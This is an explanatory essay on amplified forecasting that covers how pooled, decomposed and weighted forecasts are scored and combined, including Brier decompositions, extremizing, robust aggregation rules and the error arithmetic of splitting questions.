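# Amplified forecasting and the evidence for it

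## What amplified forecasting is and what would count as evidence for it

Amplified forecasting combines many limited judgements to produce a better prediction than any one of the judges would make alone. The judges may be people or computer models, and each may have little information about the question or only a few minutes to spend on it. Research comes from psychology, statistics and meteorology, and more recently from AI safety.

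Suppose we want to know whether a planned tram line will carry more than 50,000 passengers a day five years from now. One person could read the city's proposal and answer 60%, which is a direct forecast because it answers the whole question at once. To try to improve on that, an organiser could ask two hundred people and average their probabilities, which is pooling. She could use decomposition, splitting the question into whether the city will finish the line in time and whether enough people will ride it if it does. A judge who gives 80% to the first part and 50% to the second arrives at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The organiser could also name a transport economist and ask a crowd to predict what the economist would conclude after the six weeks needed to study the question properly. The crowd answers now, and the economist has to study only a small random share of such questions.

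### Where the word comes from

"Amplification" in this sense began as a proposal for training AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge well, such as designing a transit system. Its method gives a person several copies of an AI assistant. The person breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person assembles a final answer. The assistant then learns to produce such answers unaided, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved assistant. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies can do better than a single copy. Even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, the assistant would still have something to learn from.

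Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions. The assistant learned almost as fast this way as it did from the correct answers. The researchers say these experiments don't show whether people can usefully split interesting real questions, so forecasting took an idea from their paper but no evidence for it.

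Later the same year, Ozzie Gooen (2018) applied the idea to evaluation in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*. He suggested that people, and eventually AI systems, could predict the results of intensive evaluations of projects, research papers or risk estimates. Suppose a trusted reviewer scores papers from 1 to 10. Forecasters predict her scores for a hundred papers, she reviews ten that the organiser draws at random, and the organiser pays the forecasters by their accuracy on those ten. Since nobody knows beforehand which ten will count, the forecasters have reason to be careful about all hundred. Because the reviewer reads only ten papers, she can spend forty hours on each instead of four.

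### Three claims that need separate evidence

Testing whether amplification works means testing three separate claims. The first is that pooled forecasts are more accurate than individual ones. The second is that splitting a question into parts gives a better answer than forecasting it directly. The third is that reasoning, or weights based on what is known about each forecaster, can improve on the simple average (the unweighted mean of everyone's forecasts).

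Evidence for one of these methods can look like evidence for another. If fifty volunteers each split the tram question into parts, and the average of their results beats a lone forecaster who answered directly, averaging alone might explain the improvement. To test splitting, the organiser would also have to collect fifty direct forecasts and compare the two averages. Similarly, if a team argues for an hour and then outperforms its typical member, the average of the members' opinions before the argument might have done so too. Evidence for pooling can even count against reasoning and weighting, because the better a simple average performs, the less room there is for more sophisticated methods to improve on it.

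### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the tram line a 70% chance of reaching its target scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it falls short. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, originally added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, such as both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the score on a yes-or-no question. Tournament results sometimes use this older scale, so scores from different studies may need converting before they are compared.

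Brier wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when a forecaster gets her best expected result only by reporting her true belief.

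The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so scores closer to zero are better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20, the logarithm of the remaining 30%, if it doesn't. The probability that a given score corresponds to depends on the base of the logarithm. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the first half of a write-up of a 2019 trial of crowd predictions on the platform Foretold, compares an average score of −0.5 to being 70% confident and right. That fits base 2; with natural logarithms, −0.5 corresponds to about 61%.

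The Brier score and the log score can rank forecasters differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an example with six forecasts of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster put 50% on a win, 30% on a draw and 20% on a loss, while another put 55% on a win, 45% on a draw and 0% on a loss. The first does slightly better on the Brier score, which also counts how the remaining probability was spread. The second does better on the log score, which depends only on the probability of the win. Another forecaster in the example gave the win no chance and gets a log score of minus infinity, so their average log score will stay at minus infinity however well they forecast later.

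Scoring rules can also disagree on yes-or-no questions when scores are averaged over several of them. Suppose ten events all happen. A forecaster who said 99% for nine of them and 1% for the tenth has a Brier score of 0.098, better than the 0.123 of a colleague who said 65% every time. The colleague does better on the log score, with −0.43 against −0.47, because that score penalizes the single confident mistake so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also note that two of the best-known public forecasting sites use different scores, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. A method's small advantage on one of these sites might therefore disappear under a different score.

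A Brier score also combines three quantities that are worth measuring separately. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them in 1973, and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short way to compute them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to ten events, of which seven happen, and 20% to ten others, of which one happens. Her Brier score is 0.175.

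Now correct her numbers with hindsight, replacing each 90% with the 70% that actually occurred and each 20% with 10%. The score falls to 0.150. The difference of 0.025 measures her miscalibration, the gap between her stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Next take someone who knows only that eight of the twenty events happen and says 40% every time. He scores 0.240. The corrected forecasts beat him by 0.090, and this is her discrimination, the extent to which she separated events that happen from events that do not. The 0.240 itself follows from the base rate alone (0.4 × 0.6) and is the same for anyone who answers these questions. Put together:

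Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate term = 0.025 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.175

The split matters for amplification because calibration is easier to improve than discrimination. Zhu and Ebert point out in their material on verifying weather forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. If a crowd beats an individual only because its probabilities are better calibrated, then adjusting the individual's probabilities based on her past record might achieve the same improvement without a crowd. Pooling can also make calibration worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, reports that the average of very diverse probabilities tends to be underconfident, that is, too close to the middle.

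Because of the base-rate term, comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions can be misleading. A score of 0.15 is good where half the events happen, since always guessing the base rate would earn 0.25, but poor where one event in ten happens, since the same strategy would earn 0.09. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a further problem with geopolitical tournaments, whose questions range from elections to disease outbreaks. Unlike the base rate of rainy days, the base rate of "the first listed answer" across such a mixture has no meaning, and the calibration and discrimination figures change with the order in which the organisers happened to list the answers. They propose computing these figures under many regroupings of the answers and averaging the results. Published calibration figures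 from tournaments therefore deserve more caution than the overall scores.

### The choice of opponent

Whether an amplified forecast counts as an improvement depends largely on what it is compared with. The average individual is the easiest comparison to beat. The error of a group's mean can never exceed the average error of its members, and the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of them. Only the size of the gain is informative, because these results follow from arithmetic and hold whether the members are experts or know nothing.

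Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, measured it on an unusually large scale. They took 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economists, with 35 participants on average, and compared several forecasters:

| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest, identified afterwards | 15% |
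| Mean of all participants | 20% |
| Participant picked at random | about 22% |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model of past values | 31% |

The same crowd looks excellent against the statistical model, slightly useful against a random economist and mediocre against the winner. It beat every participant in only 1.5% of contests and most participants in 67%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation probably comes mostly from selective attention, because people retell its successes. That may be a little harsh, since a minority of very bad contests pulls these averages up. In 58% of contests, the crowd came within 5% of the true value. Still, its gain over a random participant was a modest two percentage points.

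The winner in the table is an unfair benchmark. With 35 people guessing, somebody will land close to the truth by luck, just as about one person in a thousand will call ten coin tosses correctly. Nobody could have followed that person's advice, because nobody knew in advance who it would be. A decision-maker can, however, pick the individual with the best record so far, which makes that person a much more meaningful benchmark. A fair test uses earlier questions to choose that person and later ones to make the comparison.

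Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgements has a smaller expected squared error than an individual drawn from it, where the draw may favour the more skilled. In their mathematical model, a weighted average is almost always preferable to the single best member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify that member with certainty. They also re-examined an experiment by Simmons and colleagues, who had given sports bettors information that biased their predictions and had found the resulting crowds unwise. Davis-Stober and colleagues agreed that the crowds were not particularly accurate, but they reached a different verdict because they compared the crowds with their own members and found that the crowds did better in every condition.

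Claims that argument or clever weighting improves forecasts should be tested against the simple average rather than any of these individuals, because the average takes almost no effort to compute. If a discussion produces a forecast that is more accurate than every participant's but only as accurate as the mean of their initial opinions, it hasn't improved accuracy beyond what averaging would have achieved.

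The hardest comparison to arrange is with an individual who gets the same resources. Twenty people who spend an hour each on the tram question use twenty hours, and perhaps one person with twenty hours would do better. Someone who answers eight subquestions will usually think for longer than someone who answers one, and the extra thinking might explain any improvement. This matters a lot to someone paying for forecasts, but hardly at all for training an AI system, where Christiano and colleagues only need the collaboration to give some improvement. A commenter on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* asked what made the scheme amplification in more than a trivial sense. A researcher with a hundred questions and no time could simply hire ten people to investigate ten each, and pay them by the value of their work. Few experiments include an alternative like that, so many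 of the published gains don't account for the extra resources used.

### Being right and agreeing with the evaluator

When a crowd predicts the verdict of an evaluator, the trusted person or procedure that later studies the question, the crowd's score measures agreement with the evaluator. This is reasonable to accept because many important questions have no outcome that anyone can look up, and the evaluator's verdict provides an answer to score people against. But the result is only as reliable as the evaluator.

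Crowds that predict an evaluator's verdicts equally well can differ in how often they are right about the world. Suppose an evaluator judges 80% of a set of true-or-false claims correctly, and a crowd correctly predicts her verdict on 90% of them. The crowd's own accuracy could be as high as 90%, if it differs from her only where she is wrong, or as low as 70%, if it differs from her only where she is right. If its differences are unrelated to her mistakes, its accuracy is 74%.

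An evaluator can also agree with forecasters because they influenced her. In the 2019 trial, the evaluator saw a selection of the forecasters' comments before she reached her verdicts, and the write-up acknowledges the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* instead defends an evaluator who reads only what the forecasters read. It argues that calibrated forecasters already expect, on average, what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, so for them more research only adds risk to the score. On this view, the evaluator's job is to keep the forecasters calibrated. This is sensible advice about where to spend money, but such an evaluation is a weak test of accuracy, because an evaluator who relies on the forecasters' own sources is unlikely to notice an error in them.

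A cleaner test would use questions whose answers are already on record and hide the forecasters' comments from the evaluator. The organisers of the 2019 trial were considering such a test. They also had the idea of asking forecasters for two numbers: their prediction of the evaluator's answer and their own answer. A forecaster who predicts the evaluator well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

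## The theory of averaging forecasts

When several people forecast the same question, averaging their forecasts removes a predictable amount of error. Suppose three people give the tram line 60%, 80% and 90% chances of reaching its target, and it does. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.070. Their mean forecast is 76.7%, and its squared error is 0.0544.

The difference of 0.0156 is the spread of the forecasts, meaning the average squared distance between each forecast and the mean. To see why, split each person's error into the error of the mean and the person's own distance from the mean. Squaring the sum of these two parts gives the square of each plus twice their product. Across the whole group the products cancel out, because the distances above the mean balance the distances below it. This leaves an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

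squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread = 0.0700 − 0.0156 = 0.0544

Because the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never higher than the forecasters' average squared error, and it is lower whenever they disagree. The gap doesn't depend on the outcome. If the tram line misses its target, the average squared error is 0.603 and the mean's is 0.588, so the gap is still 0.0156.

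But disagreement isn't valuable in itself. If a fourth person says 10% and the line reaches its target, the spread rises to 0.095, but the average squared error rises even more, to 0.255, so the mean's squared error nearly triples, to 0.16.

The identity also doesn't guarantee that the mean will beat the best member. The person who said 90% had an error of 0.01, far below the mean's. On a single yes-or-no question, the mean can never beat the best member, because the outcome lies at one end of the scale and somebody is always at least as close to that end as the mean. Over several questions, the mean can beat the best member if different people do best on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. Ana gave them 90% and 50%, and Ben gave them 50% and 90%. Each has a Brier score of 0.13, but their mean is 70% for both events and scores 0.09.

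### Why a bigger crowd stops helping

An organiser who is deciding how many people to recruit needs to know how their errors behave over many questions. Suppose each forecaster's errors average out to zero and have the same variance, v, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. With n forecasters, the variance of the mean's error is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from adding n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, then dividing by n². The table shows how much of a single forecaster's error variance remains after averaging.

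| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging a large enough crowd can remove almost all of the error. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten forecasts has 0.37 of the error variance of a single forecast, and the average of an unlimited number has 0.30, the same as about 3.3 independent forecasters. The remaining variance comes from correlated error, which averaging cannot cancel. The same limit applies to a pool of language models that make similar mistakes. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 have less error variance than any number with a correlation of 0.3, so finding people who use different sources can help more than finding more people.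 The formula also leaves out any bias common to all the forecasters. If they guess 10,000 passengers too high on average, so will their mean.

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a related result about voting. His jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority. Each member must have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the members must err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each member's chance is below 50%, larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

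Jurors who all rely on the same witness violate the independence condition. Suppose the witness tells the truth in 90% of trials. When she does, each juror independently has a two-thirds chance of reaching the right verdict, and when she lies, they all get it wrong. Each juror is therefore right in 60% of trials, but a majority vote can't be right in more than 90% of them, however large the jury.

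### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

A crowd's forecast can be more accurate when its members have separate evidence than when they share the same evidence, but a simple average doesn't make full use of the separate evidence.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it. Two calibrated people each investigate and say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Since the odds started at 1 to 1, each person's evidence multiplied them by 7/3. Now suppose the two found different evidence, and that among cases with the same outcome, what one finds is unrelated to what the other finds. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the starting odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both people had read the same article instead, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right answer would be 70%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%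 in both cases.

Over many questions like this one, two people with separate evidence will both say 70% in 29% of cases and both say 30% in another 29%. In the remaining 42% they disagree, and their average is 50%. When their average is 70%, the event happens 84% of the time, so the average is miscalibrated even though each person is perfectly calibrated. Averaging still helps, lowering the Brier score from 0.21 for either person alone to 0.193. But replacing 70% with 84%, and 30% with 16%, would lower it to 0.181. The simple average therefore gives a little over half of the improvement possible from their combined evidence.

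*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) cites a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident. A careful forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence keeps her forecast near the middle of the probability scale because of what she might be missing. The group has more of the evidence between them, but their average is still as cautious as their individual forecasts.

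### Extremizing and averaging log-odds

The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%. A common formula turns a probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as raising the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and larger values push the forecast further towards 0% or 100%. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, the right answer for the two people with separate evidence. If they read the same article, the right value is 1.

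Another approach is to average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. The forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90% correspond to odds of 1.5, 4 and 9. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3.78, or a probability of 79.1%, compared with 76.7% for the simple average. The two methods differ much more when one forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the simple average is 74.5% and the log-odds average is 91%.

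This makes sense if the person who said 99% has strong evidence, but it also gives a reckless forecaster a lot of influence. A single forecast of 0% or 100% would determine the result no matter what everyone else said. When Satopää and colleagues tested their methods on real forecasts, they avoided this by replacing 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9%. Averaging log-odds also doesn't replace extremizing, because two forecasts of 70% still average to 70%.

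Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, separate two reasons why average forecasts are underconfident. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best available probability is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. Even if people are equally likely to err in either direction, their mean will probably fall below 90%. The median doesn't have this problem, because half of the forecasts lie on each side of the right value.

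Baron and colleagues first thought that random error was the whole explanation, and were puzzled to find that extremizing improved medians too. Their other explanation is that forecasters allow for information they lack. Someone with strong evidence for an event may still say 60%, because other evidence could change her mind. This is good judgement for an individual, but it pulls both the mean and the median of the group towards 50%. In their model, this caution multiplies each person's log-odds by a fraction c, and extremizing with a = 1/c reverses it. If forecasters halve their log-odds, for example, a should be 2.

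The median can therefore help separate the two causes, because caution affects both the median and the mean, while random error affects only the mean. Baron and colleagues tried this on forecasts of international events, comparing people who rated themselves as more expert on a question with those who rated themselves as less expert. The best value of a for the median was 1.78 for the more expert group and 2.34 for the less expert group. For the mean, the values were 2.43 and 3.08. This fits the theory, since experts should feel that they are missing less information. But this interpretation assumes that errors fall equally often on both sides of the best available probability, which the researchers didn't test. They also mention cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already too extreme.

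### The starting probability matters too

Extremizing, or pushing a forecast away from 50%, is only right if 50% was a sensible starting point. In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the chance of rain is 30% before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 50%. Extremizing would leave the average at 50%, but the right answer is 70%, because each forecaster's evidence was enough to raise the probability from 30% to 50%.

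Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 80%, and two people with separate evidence both forecast 60%. Each has found evidence against the event, so the correct pooled forecast is lower than either of theirs, at 36%. Extremizing with a = 2 would raise it to 69%.

Every forecast includes the starting probability, or prior, so anyone combining forecasts must avoid counting it twice. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Two forecasters have separate evidence, and each arrives at odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%. But each forecaster's evidence only doubled the odds, so the right answer is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

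### The partial-information model

Many older models assume that everyone sees the same true probability with some random error, which averaging removes. Satopää and colleagues consider this implausible because it treats forecasters as if they all applied one procedure to the same data and made small mistakes. In their own model, forecasts differ because people use different information.

In one model, the relevant evidence is a pool of tiny items, positive if they favour the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the items and reports the correct probability given that sum. A forecaster who sees nothing reports 50%, and one who sees the whole pool is always certain and right.

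Suppose two forecasters each see a fifth of the pool and both say 70%. The best pooled forecast depends on how much of their information is the same:

| Information in common | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70% |
| Half of it | 77% |
| None of it | 89% |

The last figure is higher than the 84% from the earlier example because "separate evidence" has a different meaning here. In this model, the two people's evidence is unrelated across all cases, whereas in the earlier example it was unrelated only among cases with the same outcome. So knowing that two people have independent evidence isn't enough for an organiser to pool their forecasts correctly.

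The general formula resembles the one for correlated errors. Let each of n forecasters see a share d of the pool, and let any two of them have a fraction s of their information in common. First calculate

k = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth, according to the earlier formula with s in place of r. Ten forecasters who have 30% of their information in common are worth 2.7. The best pooled forecast comes from converting each probability to its position on a normal curve, averaging these positions, and multiplying the average by

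k × √((1 − d) / (1 − kd))

When everyone has the same information, k and the multiplier are both 1, so no extremizing is necessary. The multiplier grows as forecasters become more numerous, better informed and more different from each other. An organiser should therefore extremize less when the forecasters have worked together closely.

Satopää and colleagues also show that, unless everyone uses the same information, moving this kind of average slightly towards the extremes is more likely to improve it than to harm it. This helps explain why extremizing often improves forecasts in tournaments. But for some sets of forecasts, the best adjustment is towards 50% or even past it.

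### Why the forecasts don't reveal the overlap

An organiser generally can't work out from the forecasts alone how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues show this with a simple example. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one toss, which comes up heads, and each correctly says two-thirds. The organiser receives these same two forecasts whether or not they saw the same toss, but the best pooled forecast is two-thirds if they did and four-fifths if they saw different tosses.

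Their partial-information model estimates the overlap from the forecasts by treating similar forecasts as a sign of shared information and extreme ones as a sign of good information. But this works only because the model assumes a prior of 50%, equally informed forecasters and normally distributed evidence. Forecasts can also be similar because separate investigations reached the same conclusion, as in the coin example. The organiser may have to ask people where they got their information, or ask them to predict each other's answers, which can expose shared evidence.

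### Pooling rules for the worst case

Some theorists accept that the organiser won't know how the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and look for the rule that performs best in the worst case, an approach called robust aggregation. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) measure a rule by its regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how it fits together. Always forecasting 50% has a regret of at most 0.25, so a useful rule needs a lower worst-case regret.

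Without assumptions about the evidence, no rule for combining forecasts can always recover the forecast that people would make if they pooled their evidence. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and have to forecast whether the tosses match. Together they know the answer, but each person's best forecast is 50% whatever they see, so no rule can recover the answer from the two forecasts alone.

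Much better guarantees are possible if one person knows everything the other knows, even when the organiser can't tell which person that is. The simple average has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs when one person knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer, which leaves the average 25 points from the truth. Trusting whichever forecast is more extreme is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071. A rule that gives moderately more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% has a regret of 0.0225, and Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can do better.

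They also study two people whose evidence is unrelated among cases with the same outcome, as in the 84% example. If the organiser knew the prior, she could calculate the exact answer and would have no regret. Since she doesn't, Arieli and colleagues propose estimating the prior as the average of the two forecasts. Guo and colleagues later searched for a better rule by computer, treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the most damaging evidence. Chen and colleagues then found a simple formula that does about as well.

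| Rule for two forecasts | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.0625 |
| Average as a guess for the prior (Arieli and colleagues) | 0.0260 |
| Adjusted version of that guess (Arieli and colleagues) | 0.0250 |
| Computed rule (Guo and colleagues) | 0.0226 |
| Log-odds formula (Chen and colleagues) | 0.022599 |
| Lowest possible, at best | 0.022542 |

Chen and colleagues add up the log-odds of the two forecasts and multiply the sum by 0.5168. Multiplying by 0.5 would give the ordinary log-odds average, so their rule barely extremizes. It turns two forecasts of 70% into about 71%, even though the right answer would be 84% if the prior were 50%. The rule has to stay this close to the average because the prior might be 70% or higher, in which case both forecasters would have found nothing new or even evidence against the event. Someone with good reason to believe the prior is near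 50% can extremize more than these worst-case results suggest.

The calculation behind the table also assumes that complete evidence would settle the question. For forecasts of the future it often wouldn't, and Chen and colleagues study this case too. The best multiplier they find for this case is 0.585, with a regret of 0.0255. They checked their worst cases with a fine numerical search, so these figures are very precise estimates, but they haven't fully proved them.

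Arieli and colleagues show that as the number of people with this kind of separate evidence grows, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee rises back towards 0.25. One reason is that the standard of comparison improves, because someone with everybody's evidence would be almost certain of the answer. But the forecasts alone may not reveal which answer is right. In a huge crowd, three-quarters of the people might say 75% and the rest 25%. This could happen if the prior was 50% and the event is going to happen, or if the prior was 70% and the event is not going to happen. In the second case, three-quarters is a surprisingly low share, because about 96% of the crowd would have said 75% if the event were going to happen, but an organiser who doesn't know the prior can't notice this.

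Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, reach a more encouraging conclusion by assuming that evidence has diminishing returns. Roughly, each new piece is worth less to someone who already has other pieces, which rules out puzzles like the matching coins. They ask how much of the improvement over the prior a rule can guarantee, compared with someone who has all the evidence:

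| Rule | 2 experts | 5 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust an expert picked at random | 50% | 20% |
| Simple average | 71% | 34% |
| Upper limit for any rule that doesn't use the prior | 71% | 36% |
| Average, moved away from a known prior | 76% | 41% |

The proof relies partly on the relationship between spread and error. Averaging removes a lot of error when experts disagree a lot. When they mostly agree, diminishing returns imply that each already does much better than the prior, so averaging adds less. The percentages fall as the number of experts grows because the comparison is with someone who has all the experts' evidence, and a larger group has more evidence that its forecasts may not reveal.

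So an organiser who has only the forecasts can't guarantee a much better result than the simple average gives. Knowing the prior helps more than a cleverer formula. Neyman and Roughgarden use an example about economic growth, in which the prior is the historical average of 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean prediction is 1.3%, and moving it one and a half times as far from 3% would give 0.5%. The best factor to use depends on the number of experts, and the factor in their guarantee approaches 1.73 for large groups.

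Past forecasts may provide the missing prior even before anyone knows the outcomes, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities average out to the prior over many similar questions. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) develops a method that learns a cautious pooling rule from earlier forecasts alone. The method's average shortfall against the best such rule shrinks towards zero over time, provided that new forecasts follow the same pattern as the old ones.

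## The theory of splitting questions

Averaging several answers to the same question removes some of their error. Splitting combines answers to different questions, and the result can be more or less accurate than a direct forecast, depending on how well the forecaster knows the parts and how she puts them back together.

Suppose she wants to estimate how many passengers the tram line will carry each day. She could multiply the number of people who live near a stop by the number of trips each makes in a day and by the share of those trips made by tram. Or she could estimate the passengers on each of the line's three branches and add them up. These two approaches affect error very differently.

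### Multiplying and adding estimates

When a forecaster multiplies estimates, she multiplies their errors as well. If one estimate is twice the true value and another is four times the true value, their product is eight times too high. Such errors are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. Measured in powers of ten, an error of 0.3 is a factor of about 2, and an error of 1.0 is a factor of 10. If the errors in three parts are unrelated, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the product's error is

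√(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the standard deviations for the parts.

Suppose the forecaster knows little about trams, and her direct guess has a standard deviation of 1.0, or a factor of ten. If each of the three parts has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their product is 0.52, or a factor of 3.3. But if each part has a standard deviation of 0.6, the product's is 1.04, slightly worse than the direct guess, even though she knows each part much better than the whole. With three equally uncertain parts, splitting helps only if each has a standard deviation below 0.58. With ten parts, the limit is 0.32.

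The least certain part usually accounts for most of the error. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 for the number of residents, 0.1 for their daily trips and 0.6 for the tram's share. The standard deviation of the product is then 0.61. Knowing the number of residents and their daily trips exactly would reduce this only to 0.60, whereas halving the uncertainty about the tram's share would reduce it to 0.32.

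Errors do less damage when estimates are added than when they are multiplied. Suppose each of three branches carries about 10,000 passengers, and the forecaster is typically wrong by 3,000, or 30%, on each. If these errors are unrelated, her typical error on the total is about 5,200 out of 30,000, or 17%, because an overestimate on one branch can offset an underestimate on another. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, but if she puts every branch 30% too high, her total is still only 30% too high. Multiplying three estimates that are each 30% too high would give an answer that is 120% too high.

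These calculations assume that the parts are at least as easy to judge as the whole, which isn't always true. Goodwin and Wright warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the original question, or if the extra judgements tire people out (cited in a 2006 review quoted by niplav (2024), who writes about forecasting online). For example, a transport planner might know the passenger numbers of a dozen similar tram lines but not how many trips people make in a day.

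### Judging a probability in two situations

A forecaster can also split a probability according to whether some other event happens. Suppose the tram line's chance of reaching its target depends on whether the city starts charging drivers to enter the centre. She can judge the probability of a charge and the line's chances with and without one, and combine them as follows:

P(success) = P(charge) × P(success with a charge) + P(no charge) × P(success without a charge)

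If she gives 50% to a charge, and the line has a 60% chance with it and a 40% chance without it, the answer is 50%. Because this is a weighted average, random errors in her judgements can partly cancel. Suppose that all three judgements have unrelated errors with the same variance, v. Let q be the probability of a charge and d the difference it makes to the line's chances. The variance of the answer is then approximately

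v × (q² + (1 − q)² + d²)

If each judgement has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the answer's standard deviation is about 7 points. A direct judgement with a standard deviation of 10 points would be less consistent, so splitting helps here even though the forecaster doesn't know any part better than the whole question.

The benefit depends on which event she chooses. If the line had a 90% chance with a charge and a 10% chance without one, almost all of any error in the probability of a charge would carry over to the answer, and the answer's standard deviation would be nearly 11 points. If a charge made only a 20-point difference but was 90% likely, the answer would depend mostly on her estimate of the line's chance with a charge, and the standard deviation would be about 9 points. The best event to split on is therefore one that is about as likely to happen as not and makes only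 a moderate difference.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) develops a general version of this comparison. It uses a model from psychological measurement to calculate the random error of a split estimate from the characteristics of its parts, and then the percentage by which that error is higher or lower than the error of a direct judgement. Reliability here means consistency, so someone who always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly reliable. The model therefore can't show by itself that splitting makes forecasts more accurate, although *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy.

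### Chains of necessary steps

Many events require several things to go right. The chain rule gives the probability that they all do:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The rule is exact, so any error in the answer comes from the judgements, but small errors can compound. If an event requires six steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the event has a 53% chance. Someone who judges each step to be 80% likely gets 26%, so being 10 points too low on every step halves the answer. Errors in both directions do much less harm. If she is 10 points too low on three steps and 10 points too high on the other three, she gets 51%.

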